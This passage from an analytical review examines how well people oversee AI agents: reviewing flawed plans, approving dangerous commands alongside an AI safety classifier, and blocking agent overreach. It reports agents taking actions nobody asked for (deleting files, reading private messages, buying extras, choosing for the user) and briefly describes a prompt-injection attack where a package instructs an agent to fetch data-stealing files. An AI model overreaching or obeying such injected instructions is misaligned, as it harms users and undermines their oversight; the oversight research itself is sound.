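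Even the strength of this comparison is in doubt, because at least one of the published numbers must be wrong. The appendix lists p = 0.33 for the Assumptions group against the no-prompt group after correction for multiple comparisons, which would mean no reliable difference. But the odds ratio is 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.75, so the corrected p-value should be about 0.01.

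The no-prompt group's predicted accuracy is 52% as printed and 48% if the coding is reversed, so either way, people who reviewed the work without help were right about half the time. The raw results show that they did worse on flawed tasks than on sound ones, so they probably caught fewer than half of the planted errors. This is a rough inference from an analysis with known problems, but the adjusted figures offer no closer estimate of an ordinary detection rate.

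### Did the questions give the answers away?

GPT-4o wrote a separate Assumptions question for each step of each plan, with one or more plausible assumptions and usually a distractor as the options. Some options came very close to naming the flaw, so if the questions did help, the reason may not be that thinking about assumptions is especially useful.

In Task 4, the plan left out the action items that the request called for. A participant who opened the question about the last step saw the option "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness", which drew attention to the omission. In Task 2, the options for the faulty step included one about highlighting positives to maintain the team's confidence and another about presenting a balance of positives and negatives. These gave anyone who read them a strong hint that the report might be one-sided.

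The WhatIf questions contained no such hints. They used the same template for every task, asking which step was most critical and what would happen if it failed. They are particularly unhelpful when the flaw is an omission, because a participant can't select a step that isn't in the plan. The comparison between Assumptions and WhatIf therefore reflects differences in both the kind of thinking and how much people learned about the flaw.

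Participants had to open the question for only one step of their choice, so not everyone will have seen the hints. On average, participants opened several questions. The people who answered both sets of questions had access to the same hints but did not do reliably better than the WhatIf group, which suggests that the hints were not decisive.

A product could generate similar questions automatically, and they might be useful because they point to weak steps. But then people would catch errors partly because of the AI that wrote the questions. To separate the AI's contribution from people's own, an experimenter could give one group the specific questions and another a general instruction to consider what each step assumes.

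### Did people read the plan at all?

Ghosh and colleagues watched 12 other people work through the first three tasks while thinking aloud. Four read the plan first and used it to guide their reading of the draft. Five concentrated on the draft first, and the remaining three consulted the plan when needed. Only five read the source material before asking for the AI's help.

With the forcing questions, people who had ignored the plan had to look at it to answer, and many also returned to the source material. One participant had skimmed the draft of the app report and did not know how to begin checking it. The Assumptions question led them back to a particular step, where they realised the AI seemed to assume access to information that the source did not contain. Six of the 12 participants liked the Assumptions questions best, four preferred WhatIf and one preferred no questions. These interviews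 can't show which version helps people catch more errors, because each person reviewed the same two tasks three times and already knew the material by the second round.

If the online participants read as the interviewees did, they may have caught many of the flaws in the drafts, which repeated them, rather than in the plans. A person approving an agent's plan usually has no finished work to look at, so they would lose this second chance to notice the error. But without a draft to distract them, they might read the plan more carefully. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger, because no group saw a plan on its own.

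The study also cannot show which kinds of flaw are hardest to notice, because each kind appeared in only one task, with its own subject, source material and place in the sequence. If people overlooked the missing action items more often than the one-sided reporting, the reason could be that omissions are hard to see, that council minutes are dull, or that participants were tired by the fourth task. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not allow them to compare types of error.

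The plans were also short, and all except the warm-up had the same number of steps. The six steps for the app report come to about 50 words, compared with an average of 876 in the saved coding plans that Abubakar and colleagues collected. Checking a 50-word plan against a request takes about a minute, yet people still seem to have missed many of the errors. People may miss more errors in longer plans, but developers reading plans for their own projects know more about them than these participants could know about an invented library or app. They also have more to lose if the plan is wrong.

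## Do people repair faulty plans when they can edit them?

Participants in the writing experiment could only comment on a plan, and no agent acted on it afterwards. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), people could change the plan before an agent carried it out. The 248 participants, recruited through Prolific, used the agent for six everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, and worked in a simulation, so no real money moved.

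### How people could change the plans

The agent wrote each plan as an outline with up to three levels. Main step 2 might have a substep 2.1, which might have substeps of its own. The agent turned each main step into exactly one action, such as a payment or a booking, and took the details from the substeps. If a main step described two actions, the agent could leave one out. A tutorial explained this rule, and a button in the editor listed the actions the agent could take.

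People allowed to edit could rewrite the text of a step, add a step, delete a step together with its substeps, or split one main step into two.

The researchers also varied whether people supervised the agent's actions. Those who did saw each action before it ran. They could let it proceed, tell the agent what to change, or specify the action themselves, but they couldn't go back and change the plan. Of the 248 participants, 61 could only edit the plan, 64 could only supervise the actions, 60 could do both and 63 could do neither. Everyone earned a bonus of five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

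### What was wrong with the plans

He and colleagues used a language model's own mistakes instead of planting flaws. They took ten tasks from an existing collection, ran a small pilot, and chose six so that three had faulty plans and three had sound ones. Because the researchers knew where the faults were and showed everyone the same plans, the results can be read much like those of a seeded-flaw experiment.

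They scored each plan from 1 (does not cover what the user asked for) to 5 (covers everything, with all necessary details). The last column of the table shows how often the agent got the right result when nobody edited or supervised.

| Task | Fault in the plan | Score | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | One main step contains two trades | 2 | 0% |
| Pay credit card bill | No step looks up the full card number, and the user gave only the last five digits | 3 | 78% |
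| Book TV repair | The last step matches none of the agent's available actions | 3 | 44% |
| Set alarms | None | 5 | 95% |
| Book flights | None | 5 | 98% |
| Plan trip to Japan | None | 5 | 6% |

Two of the three faults were less serious than they sound. According to the paper's appendix, the agent could not complete the credit card task without the full number, yet 78% of the unsupervised runs were scored as correct. Either the agent usually managed to get the full number, or the scoring did not take the omission into account.

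The fault in the repair plan was also hard to recognise. The last step was to send the user the reservation number, which they had asked for. Only someone who compared this step with the list of available actions would have seen a problem. In the run printed in the appendix, the agent submitted the repair request a second time when it reached this step.

Even the sound plans are open to dispute. The flight request mentions an important meeting next Wednesday, but asks to fly to Amsterdam tomorrow morning and return tomorrow night. Unless tomorrow is that Wednesday, the traveller will apparently miss the meeting. A participant who distrusted the plan for this reason would have counted as wrong.

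### Two trades in one step

The currency plan is the clearest test, because its fault ruined the result every time. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and also to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. In shortened form, the plan was:

- **1.** Log in to the account
- **2.** Conduct the transactions
  - **2.1** Buy euros
  - **2.2** Sell dollars

The plan describes the job adequately, but the agent takes one action per main step, so it logged in, bought the euros and stopped without making the sale. To repair the plan, a participant had to move the sale out of step 2 and make it step 3.

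None of the 127 people who couldn't edit the plan completed both trades. Supervising the actions didn't help, because when the sale failed to appear, no step remained where they could have added it. Of the 121 people who could edit, about 14 (12%) completed both trades, calculated from the reported percentages. A few others may have repaired the plan but failed to complete a trade because of a different error, so the true repair rate could be somewhat higher.

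### More damage than repair

The next table gives the average score of each plan before and after editing.

| Task | Original | Edited, actions unsupervised | Edited, actions supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Pay credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Book TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Plan trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

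Only the currency plan improved. The credit card plan did not change reliably, and the other four got worse, including all three that had been sound. The worse plans also led to worse results. The agent set the alarms correctly 95% of the time when people neither edited nor supervised, but only 75% of the time when they could edit but not supervise.

The paper reports these averages but not how many plans people repaired or spoiled, though another of its figures allows an estimate. Across all four groups, 717 plans had the top score when the agent began work. Each person started with three such plans, so the 127 people who couldn't edit account for 381 of them. The remaining 336 belonged to the 121 people who could edit, who had started with 363. They therefore spoiled 27 more plans than they fully repaired.

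If the only full repairs were the 14 behind the successful currency trades, people spoiled about 41 of the 363 sound plans, or 11%. Each additional repair would mean one more spoiled plan. The rate may also have been higher among all participants, because the researchers excluded four people as outliers for producing more than three low-quality plans each.

Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, so inaction alone doesn't explain the failure to repair them. They used the delete button 394 times, add 183 times and split 126 times. The paper does not trace the damage to particular edits, but deletion is a plausible cause because deleting a step also removed its substeps. Some participants asked for an undo function. Being invited to edit may also have led people to think something needed changing.

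A small later experiment gave no sign that easier editing leads to better plans. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, asked 13 people at an industrial research lab to revise plans that could contain various errors. Each person used a basic editor for four questions and a more advanced one for another four. The advanced editor could rewrite a selected part of the plan and offered AI help with merging and splitting steps. It made some kinds of editing easier, but people produced slightly better plans with the basic one. They also checked less carefully as the session went on and began to accept plausible results without verifying them. The small difference in plan quality means little, because there were so few participants and most were experienced with language models.

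### Could people tell which plans were faulty?

Someone might notice a fault without knowing how to fix it. He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to "provide a correct outcome". A "no" can be a rough sign that the person noticed something wrong. The answers of the 127 people who couldn't edit are the most useful, because they all judged the original plans.

These people said no to about 13% of the faulty plans and about 13% of the sound ones. If a "no" counts as flagging the plan, their d' as a group was zero, meaning they told faulty plans from sound ones no better than chance. Distrust was only slightly higher, at about 16%, for the currency plan, which always failed. Across all four groups, the correlation between trust in a plan and its quality was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

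He and colleagues conclude that convincing but wrong plans mislead people. All the plans had a clear structure and covered most of what the user had asked for, so they looked trustworthy at a glance. Some participants' comments fit this explanation. One wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", but added that a couple had clearly needed another look.

People trusted faulty plans, but the data don't show that polish was the reason, because nobody saw the same faults in a less polished plan. People may instead not have understood well how the agent would turn the text into actions, and all three faults depended on this. A foreign exchange expert who forgot the one-action rule would have found nothing wrong with the currency plan. One of the researchers' suggestions is to show the predicted action next to each step. Readers of the currency plan could then have seen that step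 2 would lead to a purchase and no sale.

The trust question is also an imperfect measure of missed errors. People who trusted the credit card plan were usually right about the result, since 78% of the unsupervised runs succeeded. And someone who can't edit a plan has little reason to search it for faults.

All three faulty plans were for tasks that people in the pilot had rated as riskier, and participants who saw more risk in a task tended to trust its plan less. One would therefore expect participants to trust the faulty plans less than the others, even if they never noticed the faults, but they did not.

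### A sound plan that still failed

The trip to Japan shows the opposite problem. The user listed seven things to see, gave departure and return times, and set a hotel budget of 10,000 yen a night. The agent's plan was to draw up possible itineraries, show them to the user, ask for a choice, and then book hotels within the budget. He et al. gave the plan the top score.

When carrying out the plan, the agent usually chose an itinerary itself instead of asking the user. It tended to pick the first route, which did not match the request, and then booked hotels for that route. Only 6% of runs were correct when people neither edited the plan nor supervised the agent's actions. Editing alone did not help (3%), but supervision raised the figure to 23%, or 22% when people could also edit. Although supervisors could see the wrong choice, most failed to correct it or ran into another error.

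About four in five participants had said they trusted this plan. The study counts their trust as correct because the plan was sound, but almost all of those who didn't supervise got the wrong trip. The same problem occurred in other tasks. Of the 717 plans with the top score, 235 led to a wrong result. In nearly half of these cases the agent filled in a detail of an action wrongly, and in most of the rest it failed to produce a valid action. Reading the plan more carefully could not have prevented these errors, because they were not in the plan.

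### Judging plans for a robot puzzle

People do better when the plan and the problem contain everything they need to judge the plan. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of review with 30 people recruited through Prolific. In the puzzle, a robot with two grippers must move each ball to the right room. Participants saw the starting position, the goal and a plan such as "pick up ball 3, move to room 2, drop ball 3". They could check the plan by following it one move at a time, and they earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones.

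Each participant judged two plans from each of four planners, in random order. One planner was Fast Downward, a conventional search program, and both of its plans were correct. The other three used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and each supplied one correct plan and one wrong one.

| Planner | When people decided | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | After seeing the plan | 88% |
| GPT-4o | After seeing the plan | 76% |
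| GPT-4o with explanation | After reading the explanation | 88% |
| GPT-4o with revision | After seeing the revised plan | 69% |

The study does not report separate detection and false alarm rates, but the first two rows allow a rough estimate. Both Fast Downward plans were sound, so people wrongly rejected sound plans about 12% of the time. If they rejected GPT-4o's correct plan at the same rate, their 76% overall accuracy means they caught about 64% of its wrong ones. This is far better than on the everyday tasks, though people still missed about a third of the errors in a short puzzle they could check completely. The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

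Explanations improved people's decisions (p = 0.02), but the researchers wrote them by hand and stated in each one whether the plan was right or wrong. A wrong plan might come with the message that the robot had failed to move a particular ball. People judging the plain GPT-4o plans had to decide before learning the answer. The result shows that people usually follow a correct verdict, though about 12% of their decisions went against it. It doesn't show that explanations help people find errors themselves, or that explanations written by the model would help, since a model that makes a mistake in a plan may repeat it in the explanation.

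In the revision condition, participants chose one of two lines in the plan, and GPT-4o rewrote everything from that line on. The new plan could still be wrong. People's decisions were no better than with the plain plans and may have been worse, although the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.29). Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest people may have assumed a revised plan had been corrected, so they read it less critically. If so, users who send a plan back to a coding agent could also read the second version less critically.

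### What better models change

Both experiments used models that are now far behind current ones. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave several generations of models 360 newly generated planning problems. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, which was 11 more than the best conventional planner. The lead was even larger in *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), where GPT-5.2 solved all 48 of a set of very hard gripper problems, while Fast Downward solved only 7 in the five minutes allowed for each. The preference for Fast Downward that Chen, Yang and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence of how people regard language models today. Participants trusted Fast Downward more because its plans were correct, and on hard problems a current model would have that advantage.

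The model also determines how often plans are faulty, what the faults are, and whether the agent can recover from them. A current agent would probably make both trades from a single step. The rule that caused the fault was part of the software around GPT-3.5, and many agents have no such rule. So the 12% success rate on the currency task is a poor guide to how often people would repair plans today.

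However, formal puzzles state every rule and goal, so a model that solves them may still miss unstated restrictions, like the network restriction that one developer's plan did not account for. If better models make fewer simple mistakes, missed restrictions may make up a larger share of the remaining faults.

The damage people do to sound plans depends more on the reader and the editing tools than on the model, and it matters more as plans improve. The effect of editing on the share of sound plans is:

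change = prevalence × repair rate − (1 − prevalence) × damage rate

If the 14 successful currency plans were the only full repairs in He and colleagues' experiment, people fully repaired 4% of faulty plans and spoiled 11% of sound ones. Half the plans in that experiment were faulty, so at these rates editing would leave about 4 fewer sound plans in every 100. If only 10% were faulty, it would leave about 10 fewer, because there would be fewer faults to repair and more sound plans to spoil.

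Developers working on their own projects might do much better than these participants, who were also using an unfamiliar editor. An agent could prevent some of the damage by questioning harmful edits before accepting them. The formula also gives every plan equal weight, although stopping one plan that would delete the Contracts folder could matter as much as preventing several badly set alarms.

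## How often do people block a dangerous command placed among routine requests?

In most of the experiments described so far, the participants' main job was to judge a plan. But developers using a coding agent are usually busy with something else when it asks to run a command, and they have often just approved a string of harmless ones. Anthropic recreated this situation in an experiment published in August 2026, in its post announcing that new Claude Code sessions would start in auto mode.

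### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The swap changed only the text on the screen, so approving the command did no damage.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 11.6% to 15.8%). The classifier, the AI model that reviews actions in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, and the other figures in the table can be calculated from the totals.

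| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

When the testers and the classifier disagreed, the classifier was the one that blocked the command in 800 of 806 cases. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than relying on the classifier alone. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught and 5% of those it missed, which suggests that the ones it missed were also harder for people to catch.

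### Fewer catches later in the session

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the command was randomized. People who get through 50 prompts may be quicker to approve requests to begin with. Anthropic also does not give the size of the late group. If it contained 100 testers, a result of 5% would be compatible with a true rate of 2% to 11%, which is still below 17%.

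Whatever its cause, the decline explains few of the misses. If all the testers had done as well as the early group, they would have blocked about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and 874 would still have gone through. Regular breaks would not have made this kind of approval safe. Some testers may already have had a habit of approving commands from using coding agents at work.

### How much weight the result can bear

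Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused ordinary commands, so we can't calculate d', which measures how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused about 3% of ordinary commands, as Claude Code's users do, then around 30 of the 143 refusals would have happened regardless of the prompt's content, and d' would be about 0.8. If they refused ordinary commands as often as dangerous ones (13.6%), d' would be zero.

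In a separate test in March 2026, Anthropic ran an earlier version of the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. Combining this false alarm rate with the 89% detection rate would give a d' of about 3.9. The two rates come from different versions and different material, but the classifier's lead over the testers is too large for this to matter much.

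The testers' detection rate may be low partly because they had little to lose in a test environment. Anthropic does not mention any reward for refusing a bad command. A tester who noticed the danger but approved the command anyway, because the files weren't theirs and they wanted to get on with the job, would count as having missed it.

Other features of the experiment probably made the command easier to catch than it would be in real work. The testers knew they were being evaluated. The command was clearly dangerous, and because it replaced the text of another request, a tester following the agent's work could have seen that it didn't belong. Real dangerous commands often arise from the task itself. In the March test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went too far, compared with 11% of the planted commands. With only 52 real cases, that difference could be due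 to chance.

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real projects, where users had something to lose. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may include more work in which serious harm is possible.

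Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome. Auto mode lets Claude work for hours without interruption, and Anthropic reports that business customers who use it submit about 25% more code changes. The company has not published the dangerous commands or the testers' level of experience. The result also doesn't contradict its statement in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. The experiment measured how carefully people do review commands, which may be very different from how well they could review them.

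Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI tools, commented on Anthropic's post the day after it appeared. He agreed that approving every action wears people down and that auto mode is the better solution, but noted that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation, mainly of the post's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In October, Anthropic updated the post to say that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, but added no further data on human reviewers.

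### A game in which players expect threats

People did much better in a browser game about the same kind of decision. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses over 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. According to TechFeed, Alex Wauters published it two days before Anthropic's post. In each 60-second play, the player sees a coding agent's commands one at a time, below a log of its recent work, and approves or denies each. A mistake loses the player points and freezes the game for a couple of seconds. The game's introductory page, scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, calls readers "the last line of defense".

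About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. The miss rate depended heavily on the kind of threat.

| Kind of threat | Example | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Delete every file on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Add a job to the computer's scheduler | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | Install a package whose name imitates a well-known one | 33.4% |
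| Outside the scope of the task | Display the keys to the user's cloud account | 35.0% |

Players missed "npm run analyze" more often than any other command. It runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". The log above the prompt showed that this script would send data to an outside web address, yet players approved it 64.7% of the time. Two similar commands, "npm run setup" and "npm run deploy", were also among the eight most missed of the game's 37 threats. Players missed all three commands together 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other threats that sent data out or ran unknown code.

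Wauters takes this as a sign that many players did not read the log closely, which is plausible given that they had a minute to collect points. Some may have read the script without understanding it. The line they had to approve looked ordinary, but it referred to something dangerous. Willison described a similar attack when he asked for more evidence about auto mode. In his example, a software package instructs the agent to fetch some "model files" before running its tests, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data. He could not see how any version of auto mode would prevent that.

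Players also blocked many safe commands. They refused to clear out a folder of generated files 45% of the time and to free a network port 43% of the time. They refused to switch to a company's internal package source 59% of the time, so they blocked this harmless command far more often than "npm run analyze". These are the worst cases, and scalex.dev gives no overall false alarm rate. It reports that 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five. Seven percent of players approved everything. If they saw as many threats as everyone else, they account for about a fifth of all the misses.

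The miss rate fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end of the minute, whether players got through many commands or few. Wauters mentions fatigue but also suggests that players rushed to fit in a few more commands before time ran out. Rushing seems the better explanation, because players made only about ten decisions on average.

The game's figures are less precise than you would expect from 40,000 plays. Some people played more than once and could have learned the threats. A few players submitted invented scores, and one claimed to have reviewed 465 commands in the minute. The answer key is also open to dispute. Players were almost evenly split over a command that displays the settings file for the user's command line, because some developers keep passwords in that file and others don't keep anything sensitive there.

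### Why the two results are so far apart

The testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands and the players missed 34%. The gap is wider when similar commands are compared, because Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous, and the players missed only 12% of the most obviously destructive threats.

The players knew they were looking for dangerous commands, whereas the testers believed they were there to write code. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants repaired far more silent defects after seeing that they had missed some, which suggests that knowing to look for errors can matter a good deal. The players had also chosen to play, and a game about spotting dangerous commands probably attracts people who know something about them. Many seem to have come from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

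Neither group faced real consequences, but players in the game lost points for every mistake. Testers gained nothing by refusing a command and might have delayed the work. Developers on their own projects have reasons to be careful that neither group had, though they also have deadlines.

The share of dangerous commands may matter most. A player met a threat in about one prompt out of three. A tester met one in an entire session, which is less than 2% of prompts for those who had already answered 50. That difference could make people block commands much less often even if they were equally good at recognising danger. Suppose the players, who caught 66% of dangerous commands, wrongly blocked 30% of safe ones. Their d', a measure of how well they told the two apart, would be about 0.9. If the same people became reluctant enough to block only 3% of safe commands, they would catch about 17% of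 the dangerous ones, close to what the testers managed. If the players had wrongly blocked 20% of safe commands instead, that figure would be 27%. These false alarm rates are guesses, but the calculation shows that the testers need not have been much worse than the players at telling dangerous commands from safe ones.

### Rare targets in the laboratory

Psychologists have studied this problem since 2005, when Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published an experiment in which people searched for target objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the proportion of targets that people missed. This increase in misses when targets become rare is called the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports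 that changing only the prevalence has raised miss rates from about 10% to between 30% and 40% across many tasks.

When threats are rare, people catch a smaller share of them, mainly because they want more evidence before they object. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes this pattern, in which people also raise fewer false alarms and decide sooner that nothing is there. Training does not remove the effect, which also occurs among radiologists and airport screeners.

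People can miss a particular kind of target more often when that kind is rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game about airport security. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rare items may have been harder to see. Still, a developer who has learned to watch for deletions could easily miss a command that copies passwords if they have never seen an agent try it.

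This research suggests another explanation for the decline in Anthropic's experiment. The testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been tired, or 50 harmless commands may have led them to expect another. A break would help with tiredness but would not change that expectation.

Caruso and colleagues describe recent experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying blast cells, a type of immature blood cell. The rarity of these targets made people more reluctant to report them only if they received feedback on their answers. Users get no such feedback on permission prompts, which complicates the comparison. But when a user approves a command and nothing bad seems to happen, this may feel like confirmation that approval was right, even if the command did damage that has not yet come to light.

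*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards made people better at finding rare targets. But when rewards favoured one kind of target and prevalence favoured another, prevalence had the stronger influence.

In all of these tasks, people searched for something in an image, and in most they were told exactly what to look for. A command is a line of text whose danger can depend on where a file is kept or what a script contains. Rarity probably makes people less inclined to object in both cases, but we can't use the size of the laboratory effect to estimate how many dangerous commands a developer would miss.

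### Planting threats at airports

Airports routinely run seeded-flaw tests on their baggage screeners. In threat image projection, a computer adds a stored image of a threat, such as a gun or bomb, to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns immediately that the image was fake. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, explain that many countries require the system and screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

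The practice makes it possible to measure a detection rate in everyday work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, which shows why the practice is needed.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also improve detection of the real ones. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. One display in ten contained a T, and the students got no feedback on their answers. In another block of 250 such displays, the researchers added 50 with feedback. For half the students, all 50 contained a T and were scattered through the block. The other half saw the 50 added displays in one batch, and only 25 of them contained a T.

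Both versions helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. The students also spent about 3.0 seconds on displays without a T, up from 2.8. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so the students were not just saying "yes" more often. In an earlier experiment described in *Individual differences*, however, bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased false alarms as well as catches.

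When people had to look for both a T and an O, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the planted displays. Similarly, a company that occasionally showed its users a fake command to delete everything might make them better at catching deletions but do little for commands that leak data. Planted targets may also be unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that some of the images added to real bags look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding planted targets to a set of scans did not improve detection over having two people screen each scan.

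### From one command to a whole plan

Anthropic's result is strong evidence that a permission prompt is a poor safeguard when people answer dozens of them in a row. It is weaker evidence about plans, because a plan usually appears once, before the work begins, when the user may be more willing to read. The fall from 17% to 5% does not apply to someone reading the first plan of the day, but the low-prevalence effect might if nearly all the plans that person has seen were sound.

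A plan is harder to check than a permission prompt in one respect, because a reader can stop before reaching the bad step. This makes checking a plan more like screening baggage, where a bag holds many harmless things and perhaps one dangerous one. In the laboratory, people look at fewer of the objects in each image when targets are rare. Similarly, a user who expects a sound plan might read the first few steps and skim the rest.

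Plans and commands also reveal different flaws. In the shared-drive example, step 5 of the plan says to delete the originals. If the agent turns this into a command that deletes whole folders, only the prompt shows the danger. If the plan lacks the step that checks the copies, the prompt shows an ordinary deletion of the right files, with no sign that a check is missing. An experiment that plants single commands can't measure how often people notice such omissions.

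Some flaws are visible at both stages, such as a plan that openly proposes to delete the Contracts folder. If a user catches half of these when reading the plan and 14% of the rest when the command appears, 57% never take effect. If a classifier that blocks 89% of the commands replaced the user at the second stage, the figure would be about 94%. Both figures assume that flaws the user misses in the plan are no harder than average to catch later. That is doubtful for a person, because someone who has just approved a plan to delete a folder will probably expect the agent to ask to delete it.

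## Do people stop an agent that goes beyond what they asked for?

An agent can take a step that is harmless in itself but that nobody requested, such as buying travel insurance along with a flight. Researchers call this overreach. To recognise it, a reviewer has to compare the action with the request and decide how much the request implied, because the same purchase is fine if the user wanted it. By contrast, a command that deletes every file on a computer is dangerous whatever the user asked for.

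In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The participants, recruited in August 2026 through the testing service UserTesting, all worked outside the software industry. The assistant sorted out their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for these tasks, and the other seven were planted to overreach them. Everyone saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, including any price or recipient, and nothing real was bought or sent. Yan preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

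### Three ways of giving permission

Each participant used one of three permission designs.

| Design | People | Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 34 | The person allowed or denied all 18 actions | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model first | 44 | A language model let 8 actions run and passed 10 to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Own rules | 35 | Rules the person had set in advance allowed an action, blocked it or sent it back to them | 10.9 | 39.6% |

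People in the own-rules group set one rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They could choose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never". Five of the required actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

In the model-first design, the model referred all seven overreach actions and three required ones to participants for approval. Refusing all ten would have stopped the overreach, but the user would have lost their ride to the airport. Participants knew they would see only actions the assistant was unsure of, so each request was a hint that something might be wrong. They still approved 46% of the overreach actions, compared with 40% among people who had to review every action.

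The approve-everything group is the closest to a standard seeded-flaw experiment. They blocked 59.6% of overreach and 5.9% of required actions (false alarms), which gives a d' of about 1.8. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, who blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. But this group's only job was to supervise the assistant, and 39% of their prompts were overreach.

The d' is rough because it pools 34 people who may have had very different thresholds for objecting, which tends to make the figure too low. It also pools seven actions that people treated very differently, and leaving out one of them, a call to the airport, raises d' to about 2.0. People may also refuse a required action even though they recognise it as part of the task, for example because they prefer to book their own ride.

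### What people approved

The next table shows how often people approved each overreach action when the assistant asked. The numbers in the last column vary because people in that group saw a prompt only if their own rule required one.

| Overreach action | Approve everything | Model first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
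| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
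| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| All prompts for overreach | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

People who had written their own rules approved the most overreach in every row, even though they had just thought about what they wanted to forbid. They chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, the person approved 133 at the time and 15 ran automatically.

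### Why did people with their own rules approve more?

Part of the gap between 66.8% and 40.3% comes from who saw the prompts. People who chose "never" for private information got no prompts about private messages, so the 66.8% leaves out their refusals. The people who still got prompts had not ruled the action out, so they would approve more often.

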